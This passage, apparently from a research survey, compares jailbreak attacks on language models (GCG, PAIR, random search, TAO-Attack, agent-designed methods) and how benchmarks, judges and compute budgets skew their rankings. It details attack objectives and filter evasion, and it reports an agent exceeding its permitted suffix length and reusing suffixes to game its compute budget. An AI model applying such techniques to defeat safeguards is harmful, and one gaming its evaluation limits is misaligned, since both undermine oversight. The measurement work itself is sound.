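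The pattern doesn't always recur, either. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports the effect of R2D2 training on three small models. On StableLM-2-1.6B, PAIR's success rate after training was 34.3% and GCG's was 11.4%, as HarmBench would lead one to expect. On H2O-Danube3-4B the order was reversed, with 18.6% for PAIR and 35.7% for GCG. PAIR's rate had fallen by 68.5 points and GCG's by only 38.6, although the training used GCG. The protection can thus spread to readable prompts. However, the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that approaches the forbidden subject over several turns, fell by less than three points on each of the three models.

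### JailbreakBench

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) came out two months after HarmBench and set up a public leaderboard with 100 behaviors. About half were new, and the rest came from earlier collections, including HarmBench. The benchmark accepts white-box, black-box and transfer attacks and scores them all the same way. Attackers may not prefill the answer or change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Submitters also provide their prompts so that others can rerun them.

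The initial tests compared four attacks. PAIR again used Mixtral to write its prompts, and GCG was tested on the two GPT models only with prompts transferred from Vicuna.

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |
| A popular jailbreak from the web | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

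GCG again beat PAIR on both open models and lost to it on both closed ones. Neither matched the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which scored 90% on Llama 2, compared with 3% for GCG. Random search used a handwritten template and a ready-made starting suffix, so here too its results cannot be cleanly compared with those of gradient-based search. The benchmark reports an average of 25 queries for random search on Llama 2, which excludes the work of preparing the template and suffix.

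A prompt publicly available on a website got the best result on Vicuna but failed on every request to the other three models. Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had patched its models against it.

GCG's 3% success rate on Llama 2 is far below its 34.5% on HarmBench's self-contained requests. Chao and colleagues attribute GCG's lower rates mainly to harder behaviors and a stricter judge. They also sent the successful prompts to the same models again, behind various defenses. A filter that rejects improbable text cut GCG's rate on Vicuna from 80% to 3%, but left PAIR's at 69%. This is a minimal test, since nobody had adapted the attacks to the filter, but it shows a practical disadvantage of the strings GCG produces.

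### Shared benchmarks in 2026

Both 2024 benchmarks ran a white-box attack using the open models' own gradients. Several 2026 evaluations omit such attacks or use GCG only in its transferred form. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) excludes methods that need a model's internals, except for prompts those methods have produced on another model. *DACE* (2026) tests a defense with OpenRT, a toolkit that runs GCG alongside PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN. Here GCG optimizes its suffix on a surrogate, an open model used in place of the target, so the result depends on how well the suffix transfers. A low GCG score in such a test does not measure what an attacker with the target's weights could do.

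The labor of reimplementing other people's attacks once limited comparisons like HarmBench, but it is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to turn published papers into working code. They reproduced 30 attacks, with success rates that averaged 0.26 points above the published ones, although results that were too high and too low can cancel out in that average. They also ran all 30 attacks against ten models with a single judge.

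MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains standard tests for AI systems, published its first complete jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. They sent every request first as it was and then in versions disguised by known jailbreak techniques. The main result is the "resilience gap":

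$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

where $\mathrm{NVR}$ is the share of responses that do not violate the benchmark's safety standard. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, a gap of 7.57 points.

The tester in this benchmark sends one prompt and reads one answer. All eight models have open weights, so Maple and colleagues could have run GCG on all of them, but they left attacks that need internal access out of this release. They wanted to test systems through the prompt, as users encounter them, and to apply the same procedure to single models and to models surrounded by filters. This approach makes sense for a product behind an interface, but it omits attacks that anyone can carry out on a model they can download.

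The attacks are also fixed. Maple and colleagues took twelve techniques from papers, practitioners and the public, and left one out of the results because the judge could not handle it. They did not develop new attacks or adapt the old ones over several turns, as PAIR and TAP do. The 7.57-point gap therefore measures resistance to well-known techniques. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already warned, using HarmBench as an example, that even a large set of unadapted attacks can make models look much more robust than they are.

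The three smaller models, with at most 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger models had a negative gap, so they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including errors by the judge and real robustness. They also suggest that these models may refuse any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, whatever the content, much as adding a suffix made R2D2 refuse requests that it would sometimes have answered otherwise.

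## How judges, budgets and repeated attempts change the ranking

Every benchmark must choose a judge, a budget and a rule for counting successes, and a different reasonable choice can change which attack ranks first. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such choices by running eight attacks on three open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scoring the results with three judges.

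### The same attacks under three judges

Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. A classifier fine-tuned on human preferences between pairs of answers gives each answer a risk score. The usefulness judge is Qwen3-30B, an open model instructed to rate how specific and convincing an answer is and to give refusals zero. The results for PAIR, which needs only text, and GCG, which needs gradients, were as follows.

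| Judge | Llama 2: PAIR | Llama 2: GCG | Vicuna: PAIR | Vicuna: GCG | Qwen3: PAIR | Qwen3: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 88% | 34% | 96% | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Classifier | 60% | 4% | 44% | 36% | 34% | 24% |
| Usefulness judge | 8% | 18% | 34% | 34% | 20% | 28% |

On Llama 2, the black-box attack appears more than twice as effective as GCG, the white-box attack, when responses are judged by keyword matching. Under the usefulness judge, GCG scores 18% and the black-box attack 8%.

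The reversal is weak evidence because the two rates represent nine and four successes out of 50 requests, and Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once, without significance tests. PAIR's fall is much harder to attribute to chance. It passed keyword matching on 44 requests and the usefulness judge on four, so on at least 40 requests it avoided a refusal without getting much help. Any bias in the usefulness judge should have raised PAIR's score, because PAIR used the same Qwen3 model to score attempts during its search.

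Both attacks ran on reduced budgets. PAIR was limited to nine answers per request, compared with the 90 its developers had allowed, and GCG ran for 250 rounds instead of 500. PAIR also submitted three final answers per request, while GCG submitted one. The table is therefore better evidence about the judges than about the attacks.

The largest change came from an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, for which models have little training data. Across the three models, it scored 96.0% under keyword matching, the highest of the eight attacks, and 2.7% under the usefulness judge, the lowest. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

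The judges can't be ranked from lenient to strict, though. DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction, scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the usefulness judge. There were no human labels to show which judge was wrong. Perhaps neither was, since judges can define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) makes this point about six common judges.

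### Empty jailbreaks

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had already argued that published success rates were full of answers that helped nobody. Yong and colleagues, for example, had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and they printed the opening of what looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, read the complete answers and found them mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a score that takes usefulness into account:

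$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms are ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. An answer that agrees to help but offers nothing specific or convincing scores zero, as a refusal does. Nguyen and colleagues took the instructions for their usefulness judge from this work.

To test the StrongREJECT score, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to 17 kinds of jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank less effective attacks higher. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.90 for the two versions of StrongREJECT and 0.82 for HarmBench's judge.

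They explain this by arguing that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. They sent jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered anyway. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to get worse answers from Dolphin. They also applied the attacks to harmless multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o's scores fell in the same pattern. An attack can therefore make a model comply while lowering the quality of its answer, and keyword matching detects only the compliance.

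HarmBench counts flawed attempts as successes, so it measures whether a model's training stops it from attempting a harmful request, while StrongREJECT comes closer to measuring what an attacker would gain. Mazeika and colleagues checked that HarmBench's judge could handle awkward cases, such as a refusal followed by compliance, or harmful text unrelated to the request. Many earlier judges failed this check. Answer length can change keyword-matching results by up to 30%, possibly because a longer answer is more likely to contain a listed phrase.

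Even the better judges have trouble with the output of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them, including HarmBench's, with 6,642 human labels and found that they did little better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out plain refusals that are easy to classify. The result makes the HarmBench judge's 93% overall agreement with people a poor guide to doubtful cases, and an attack that makes many attempts will produce many of these. Because the sample was so hard, though, the result does not mean that half of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

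### What repeated attempts do

If a model complies with a request with probability $p$ each time, independently of earlier attempts, the formula for repeated sampling becomes simpler. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$P(\text{success within }K)=1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is $1-0.99^{90}$, or about 60%. PAIR's developers allowed 90 attempts, but PAIR learns from failed attempts, so attacks like it may not follow this formula exactly.

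The formula applies to one request at a time, and putting an average $p$ into it can give badly wrong estimates. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sent unchanged requests to Llama 3.1 8B up to 1,000 times each. A single attempt succeeded for 12% of requests. If every request had the same 12% chance, ten attempts would succeed for 72% of them and a hundred for practically all. The measured rates were 31% and 56%, and 1,000 attempts reached only 71%. The model answers some requests fairly often and others hardly ever, so additional attempts add fewer and fewer successes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore models how the chance of success varies across requests, fitting that distribution to a few attempts per request and using it to estimate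 success over many.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried repeating requests without any attack. Llama 2 was first asked each of the 50 requests once, and none of the three judges counted any answer as a success. They then collected 100 answers to each request at a common default randomness setting. The success rate rose to 100% under keyword matching, 50% under the usefulness judge and about 42% by their own informal reading. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request, but many seem to have been real. The best of the eight attacks on Llama 2, DeepInception, reached only 30% under the usefulness judge. A low score for an attack may therefore reflect how few answers it was allowed.

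Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed answers as successes, and these errors are independent, 50 failed answers to one request have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one false "success". In one case in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for false positives.

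### When two success rates answer the same question

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must estimate them accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it had.

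Their main example of such a failure is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their own method, which only varies the random sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. But their method drew eight answers at each of 49 settings and kept the highest-scoring of the 392, while GCG got one answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers 98% of the time.

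Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that a single answer succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting. The settings mattered mainly when the tester could keep the best of many answers. In another test, they had Llama 2 7B answer each unchanged request 50 times at a high randomness setting, and 83% of requests succeeded. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 published attacks, and the best scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

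The same mismatch can determine whether a white-box or a black-box attack ranks higher. Beyer and colleagues scored PAIR and GCG with one answer per request and with 50, on four models, the last two of which have extra defenses against jailbreaks.

| Target | PAIR, 1 answer | GCG, 1 answer | PAIR, 50 answers | GCG, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 18% | 25% | 44% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 32% | 36% | 65% |
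| Llama 3 8B, defended | 1% | 3% | 5% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, defended | 2% | 6% | 12% | 37% |

GCG beats PAIR on all four models when both get the same number of answers, but PAIR beats GCG on all four when PAIR gets 50 answers and GCG gets one. Published comparisons often resemble the second case, because GCG's standard procedure scores one final answer while PAIR's scores an answer at every step. Beyer and colleagues had people check samples of the judge's positive verdicts, and the checkers confirmed only 54% to 59% of them, but GCG was still ahead after correcting for this. The result does not settle which attack is better, because the researchers ran PAIR as a single conversation of up to 20 rounds, and equal numbers of answers do not mean equal amounts of computation.

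The number of answers per request also affects the ranking of models. Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one answer and less safe with 50.

Validity fails when the judge makes different mistakes on different attacks. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge passes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes, the expected measured rate is

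$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

A judge can rank two equally effective attacks differently even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose each attack succeeds half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the attempts for each. If it counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes for one attack, the measured success rate is 46%. If it counts 90% and 30% for the other, the measured rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that gibberish suffixes cause more of the strange answers that judges wrongly count as successes. That would inflate GCG's measured success rate, but they did not measure this effect.

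The choice of requests can also undermine validity. Chu and colleagues' list of harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Answering it is not a safety failure, so a high attack success rate on such requests does not show that a model is unsafe.

### One attack, many settings

An attack's settings can reverse a ranking even when the judge stays the same. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that rewriting, in which the target model rephrases the request, beat DeepInception by 64% to 32%. Rewriting had five parallel searches of up to five rounds, while DeepInception had one answer. When they allowed DeepInception five answers and cut rewriting to a single search, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. The change removed some of rewriting's starting points as well as some of its attempts, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. *MT-JailBench*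 (2026) raises the same problem for multi-turn attacks, where a higher success rate may come from better prompts or just from a larger search budget.

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) want researchers to report results for every setting they tried. They ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with each of its three sets of instructions for one, two and three rounds. The best of the nine combinations succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average was 39.7%. Counting a request as a success if any combination worked raised the rate to 88%, because different instructions worked on different requests.

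Maple and colleagues discuss the objection that a real attacker would use the best setting, so its score is the one that matters. They reply that a real attacker could also try several settings, in which case the best setting's score understates the danger. But their figure of 88% probably overstates the benefit of variety, because trying every setting also means making more attempts, and they did not test how well the best setting would do with the same number of attempts.

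### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between a white-box and a black-box attack is informative about the value of internal access only if it holds the other causes of a difference fixed:

- The target model, including its system prompt, its randomness setting and the length of its answers.
- The requests, all of which the model really ought to refuse. Results for each request show whether the attacks succeed on the same ones.
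- The definition of success and the final judge. The judge should play no part in either search, and people should check its verdicts separately for each attack.
- The number of answers scored per request and the rule for combining them. Unchanged requests, sampled equally often, provide the baseline.
- The search budget, including gradient calculations and any helper models.
- The effort spent on choosing settings, with neither attack cut down from its usual strength.
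- The starting prompt and the objective. Ideally, the same search runs once with the internal information and once without it.

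## Comparisons at equal computing cost

Equal search budgets are hard to arrange because attacks spend their effort on different things. GCG runs hundreds of short inputs through the target in every round, while PAIR needs two other models to write prompts and judge answers. Researchers put such attacks on one scale by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs. A model with $N$ parameters needs about

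$$C_{\mathrm{fwd}}\approx 2NL$$

operations to process $L$ tokens, and a gradient calculation costs about twice as much on top. The count covers helper models and doesn't depend on the hardware, but it leaves out anything the attacker prepared in advance. A list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as free.

### Five attacks, with and without a limit on strange text

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured five attacks this way: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, and BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time from tokens to which the target model assigns high probability. They attacked ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests, leaving out those for copyrighted text. They gave every model the cautious system prompt written for Llama 2 and scored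 the answers with HarmBench's judge.

They also asked whether gibberish attacks would survive a filter. From a trillion tokens of ordinary text, they counted how often each token follows each other token. The perplexity of a stretch of $W$ tokens is then

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\Big(\prod_{n=2}^{W}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\Big)^{\frac{1}{W-1}}$$

which is high when the text contains rare pairs. Their filter rejects a prompt if any eight tokens in a row exceed a threshold that 99.9% of natural passages stay under. With the attacks unchanged, it cut random search from 89% to zero and left GCG with at most 3% on any model, while PAIR hardly noticed it.

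Boreiko and colleagues adapted all five attacks to get past the filter, because an attacker who knew about it would do the same. The adapted random search drew tokens from the 100,000 most common pairs and kept a change only if the prompt still passed the filter. GCG considered only replacements that passed, and PAIR discarded prompts that failed.

| Attack | What it uses from the target | Average ASR, no limit | Average ASR, adapted to the limit |
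|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Token probabilities | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Gradients | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Token probabilities | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Text | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Token probabilities | 10% | 10% |

GCG beat PAIR on nine of the ten models, both with and without the limit. Searching over tokens therefore keeps its lead over a language-model attacker even when the tokens have to look fairly ordinary. JailbreakBench had shown that filters weaken GCG, but this is mostly because the attack had not been adapted to evade them. Random search, which uses no gradients, was the clear winner. It beat GCG on every model, for instance by 95% to 9% on Llama 3 8B.

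PAIR again used Mixtral as its attacker and judge, and it could try at most 60 prompts per request. Each attack kept its own stopping rule, so the study reports how much computation the attacks used but doesn't equalize it. More computation might have helped PAIR. This is less likely for GCG, since it ran at its full original settings.

Random search had its worst result, 46%, on Gemma 7B. It quickly made the target first token likely, but the model often refused right after that token, which is the risk of scoring an attack by a single token.

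Using a fixed computing budget can itself be misleading. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, the pair-counting filter lowered random search's success rate from 90% to 62% and raised the median computation from $3.4\times10^{16}$ to $5.2\times10^{16}$ operations. A filter that used Llama 2's own perplexity also lowered the success rate to 62%, but the attack then took $2.3\times10^{17}$ operations because checking each candidate required running the model. An evaluator with a budget of $10^{17}$ operations would have concluded that the second filter was much safer. Compared with the first filter, it only increased the computation the attack needed, which offers some protection against attackers with little money.

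### How much the template contributes

Random search has an advantage over GCG because it begins with a handwritten template and a ready-made suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues report results for adding these parts one by one, on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Target | Template alone | With random search | With random search from an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
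| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, template rewritten for it | 72% | – | 100% |

The template alone achieved nothing on the Llama models, so it can't explain the results there. On weaker models it accounts for nearly all of the success. With no search, it scored 90% on Phi-3-Mini and 100% on the much larger Nemotron-4-340B. The GPT-4o results show that the template and the search depend on each other. The standard template had a success rate of zero, and random search barely raised it. After the researchers rewrote the template, using the model's token probabilities as a guide, it scored 72% before any search.

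Andriushchenko and colleagues did not test random search without a template, or GCG with the template and starting suffix that random search used. Without the second test, we cannot tell whether random search beat GCG in Boreiko's study because it is a good search method or because it started much closer to success.

*Claudini* (2026), a study of attack algorithms designed by coding agents, compares GCG with a version of random search that has no template or prepared suffix and scores the whole target rather than only its first token. Both methods therefore minimize the same loss. The task was to make a model output ten random tokens, using a 15-token suffix and $10^{17}$ operations. Averaged over five models, random search ended with a loss of 12.33, against 4.43 for GCG. At a loss of 12, the model is still extremely unlikely to output the target, so random search made little progress without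 its template.

This is about the cleanest evidence available that gradients help a search over tokens, but the task is not a jailbreak. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) describes RAILS, a random search that uses no handcrafted templates and scores the whole opening of the reply, and concludes that it matches or exceeds gradient-based methods at red-teaming. In *Claudini*'s test, RAILS ended at 13.01, even worse than the stripped-down random search, although none of its parts had to be removed.

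The two findings can both be right. A model has many ways to begin a harmful answer, and a large number of suffixes may lead it to one of them. Far fewer outputs count as success when the goal is a specific string of ten random tokens, and changes made without gradients will rarely move the model toward it. Gradients would then matter more when the wanted output is improbable and exact than when the model is already close to complying.

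### What a small budget buys

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that use little computation. They attacked ten models with up to about 8 billion parameters, using GCG, PAIR and jailbreak templates chosen at random from a fixed set of eight. Each attack had ten steps per request. They then calculated the average computation needed for half of the requests to succeed at least once, given here in trillions of operations (TFLOPs).

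| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates | ASR after ten steps (GCG / PAIR / templates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 | 99% / 99% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 | 73% / 97% / 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 | 54% / 79% / 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31 | 21 | 36% / 98% / 86% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 | 67% / 75% / 83% |

GCG needed the most compute to reach 50% on all of them, mostly because each GCG step tests 128 candidates, while a template attempt needs one answer from the target and one verdict from the judge. The study ran GCG for only ten steps, or 1,280 candidate evaluations. That is half a percent of the 256,000 in a full run, so the results show how GCG performs when stopped almost at the start.

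Even so, the result suggests that a tester with a few hundred TFLOPs per request should try templates first and PAIR second. Boreiko's median for random search on Llama 2 7B was about 34,000 TFLOPs, and at that scale the token-level searches did better than the language-model attacker. The ranking of the attacks probably changes somewhere between these two budgets, but nobody has found where, because the studies use different models and judges.

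The amount of computing an attack needs also depends on how the developer trained the model. Extra safety training lowered PAIR's success rate against Qwen3 4B from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Someone who tested the two versions only with GCG would have concluded that the safety training had made the model easier to attack.

### Optimizing a prompt or drawing more answers

An attacker can also use less computation on search and more on generating answers. Based on the figures above, a full GCG run on a model with 7 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens takes about $3.6\times10^{17}$ operations, while one answer of 250 tokens takes $3.5\times10^{12}$. The computation needed to optimize a single suffix could therefore generate about 100,000 answers, or about 10,000 if a judge with 8 billion parameters also has to read 2,000 tokens for each, as in the study by Ehghaghi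 and colleagues.

Suppose that $t$ rounds of optimization give a prompt that works with probability $p_t$ per answer, and that the attacker then draws $K$ answers. With a budget $C$, the problem is to choose $t$ and $K$ so as to

$$\text{maximize}\;\;1-(1-p_t)^K\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\,c_{\text{round}}+K\,c_{\text{answer}}\le C$$

where $c_{\text{round}}$ is the cost of a round and $c_{\text{answer}}$ the cost of an answer with its verdict. In the example, one GCG round costs as much as 20 judged answers. While $p_t$ is one in a million, 20 more answers are worthless and the attacker should keep optimizing. Once $p_t$ reaches 1%, those 20 answers have an 18% chance of containing a success, and another round would have to improve the prompt a great deal to be worth as much.

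Standard GCG uses its whole compute budget for optimization and then samples one answer. This looks like a poor way to divide the budget, because in tests by Beyer and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 50 answers instead of one doubled GCG's success rate. Under the compute estimates assumed here, generating and judging the other 49 answers would add about half a percent to the computation for a full run.

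Sending the unchanged request 1,000 times succeeded for 71% of requests in the same study, and would take about a tenth of the computation of a full GCG run. This comparison somewhat overstates how well repetition works, because with more answers to grade, the judge has more chances to wrongly count one as a success. Still, the result makes it harder to justify any attack that needs $10^{17}$ operations.

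*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* is the extreme case, in which the attacker uses the entire computing budget to sample answers and varies the prompts only by random edits. If its disputed power law held, a tester could use it to decide whether to sample more answers. The random edits seem to be a weak form of search. *Claudini* turned Best-of-N into an optimizer that kept edits that lowered the loss, and this version finished near the bottom of the table, at 15.73. However, it lacked the judge and independent draws that probably make the original work.

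### Better attacks from the same gradients

On the white-box side, researchers have spent three years improving GCG. *TAO-Attack* changes both the objective and the way the search picks tokens. Its first loss adds a penalty for refusing after the compliant opening:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=-\log p(x_T\mid x)+\alpha\log p(r_j\mid x,x_T)$$

Here $x$ is the request with its suffix, $x_T$ is the target opening and $r_j$ is a refusal the model gave earlier. The search works against one such refusal at a time. When the model produces the opening, a second loss replaces $r_j$ with whatever the model wrote next, which pushes the search away from harmless continuations. If the model refuses again for three steps in a row, the search returns to the first loss.

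The method first keeps the swaps whose direction best matches the gradient, then favors the longer steps among them, to avoid choosing long steps in poor directions.

The comparison with earlier attacks used harmful requests from AdvBench, the collection that accompanied GCG. People made the final check on the successes.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 54% | 92% |
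| AutoDAN | 100% | 26% | 96% |
| PAIR | 94% | 10% | 90% |
| TAP | 94% | 4% | 92% |
| I-GCG | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TAO-Attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |

I-GCG, a variant of GCG that predates *TAO-Attack*, changes several tokens at once, uses more elaborate openings, and starts from a suffix that worked on an easy request. The same kind of start had doubled random search's success rate on Llama 2. With a fixed starting suffix instead, the success rate on that model fell to 68% for I-GCG and 92% for *TAO-Attack*. *TAO-Attack* still takes less time overall, because it needed 305 rounds on average against I-GCG's 604 and each round takes at most a quarter longer. However, the study counts rounds rather than operations and ran PAIR and TAP at their usual settings, so it doesn't show which attack would succeed most often with equal computation.

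A test of I-GCG's parts shows that most of its improvement over GCG came from changing the loss. GCG with I-GCG's style of opening succeeded on 55% of requests, and the better choice of tokens raised this to 65%. Switching to the first of the new losses, without the elaborate opening, raised it to 100% and cut the average number of rounds from 620 to 261. A text-only attack can make a similar improvement by changing what its judge rewards, so access to the weights gives no special advantage in this respect.

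The gains are also mostly limited to the model whose gradients the attacker has. One suffix optimized on Vicuna worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for GCG, but on at most 8% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

### Attack algorithms written by coding agents

*Claudini* used AI agents to search for improvements to GCG. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It received implementations of 33 published attacks, their scores, and a script that tested any new method with a fixed number of operations. In each cycle, the agent used the earlier results to write a new search algorithm, then ran it on a cluster of graphics processors to get its score. The agent did not write jailbreak prompts itself. The researchers then ran the finished algorithms on targets that the agent had not seen.

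One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that decides whether a message breaks a given safety policy. An attack succeeded if the model passed a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its methods on a single request, using $10^{15}$ operations. The final test used 40 other requests, all related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with $3\times10^{17}$ operations for each. The best published attack succeeded on 47.5% of them. The best methods from two independent runs of the agent succeeded on 75% and 80%, and the two methods used quite different algorithms.

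The other experiment used the random ten-token targets, which rule out tricks that depend on the meaning of the text. The agent worked on three models in turn, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, for 100 trials. For comparison, the researchers took 25 of the published methods and ran 100 trials of automatic tuning on each, changing its settings but not its algorithm.

| Method | Average loss on new targets, five models |
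|---|---|
| Random search without its template | 12.33 |
| GCG, original settings | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.26 |
| TAO-Attack's token selection with GCG's loss | 3.26 |
| Best published method, original settings | 3.23 |
| Best published method, tuned | 2.51 |
| Best agent-designed methods | 1.85 |

The agent did not use two of the five models in its work. On one of them, Llama 3 8B, a leading agent-designed method reached a loss of 0.40, while the best tuned competitor reached 2.01. But on Gemma 2 2B, ADC, an unmodified method from 2024, did better than anything the agent wrote, and on Llama 2 7B, plain GCG with tuned settings beat all the agent's leading methods.

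The harder test was on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is asked to process. The attack had to make the model print a particular word instead of doing its task. On the 70-billion-parameter version, methods developed only on random tokens and smaller, unrelated models succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best tuned competitor succeeded in 82%. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the highest success rate was 92%, from a method that another agent, Kimi K2.6, had designed.

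These attacks fed tokens directly into the model. Some of the resulting strings would split into different tokens if typed as text, and might stop working. This doesn't affect a tester who has the weights, but an attacker who has to type into a chat window may succeed less often than the reported rates.

The agents depended heavily on existing methods. When the researchers gave them only GCG instead of the full library, but still allowed internet access, Opus's best training loss on Qwen2.5 7B was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the library. GPT-5.5's was 6.03, compared with 1.06. Opus partly compensated by finding another published method online and downloading a small model to run it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. Even with the library, nearly all the progress came from combining and tuning known methods. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a search moving again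 when it was stuck.

The agents also tried to get around the computing budget. Late in one run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted size, tried different random seeds to find a lucky one, and started each search from the best suffix of the previous search. Reusing suffixes brought the training score close to perfect but didn't improve results on new requests. *Claudini* counts this reuse as cheating because the total no longer includes the earlier runs' computation. However, the standard forms of random search and I-GCG also start from a suffix found earlier, and published totals often leave out the computation used to find it. That computation can be justified if the suffix helps with many requests, but it should then be divided among them.

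### GCG as a stand-in for white-box access

HarmBench, JailbreakBench and many smaller studies use GCG to represent everything a tester could do with gradients. GCG was the best gradient-based method in 2023, and its low scores were often taken as evidence that gradients add little. On Llama 2 7B, however, GCG scored 54%, while its successors score 100% with the same access. In the random-token test, changing only GCG's settings was enough to match the best methods published in the following years at their original settings. GCG's losses to PAIR or TAP by 10 or 20 points therefore can't be attributed to gradients in general, and its wins may understate the benefit of having the weights.

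*Claudini*'s gains cannot simply be added to the old scores. A lower loss on random tokens does not necessarily produce a proportional increase in jailbreaks, and some of the old failures had little to do with search quality. R2D2 refused almost any prompt with a suffix attached, so a more efficient search for suffixes might have failed on it too.

HarmBench also handicapped black-box methods by using Mixtral instead of the stronger GPT-4 to judge their attempts during the search, and these methods have improved since. *Claudini* did not compare its attacks with PAIR, TAP or any later language-model attacker. It also did not ask its agents to design attacks that use only text, though they could have done so with the same loop and a judge to score the attempts. Its results show how far earlier white-box attacks fell short of what their access allowed. Measuring how much the access itself helps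 would require a second run with the same agents and the same number of trials and operations, but without the weights.

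## Attacks fitted to particular defenses and deployed models

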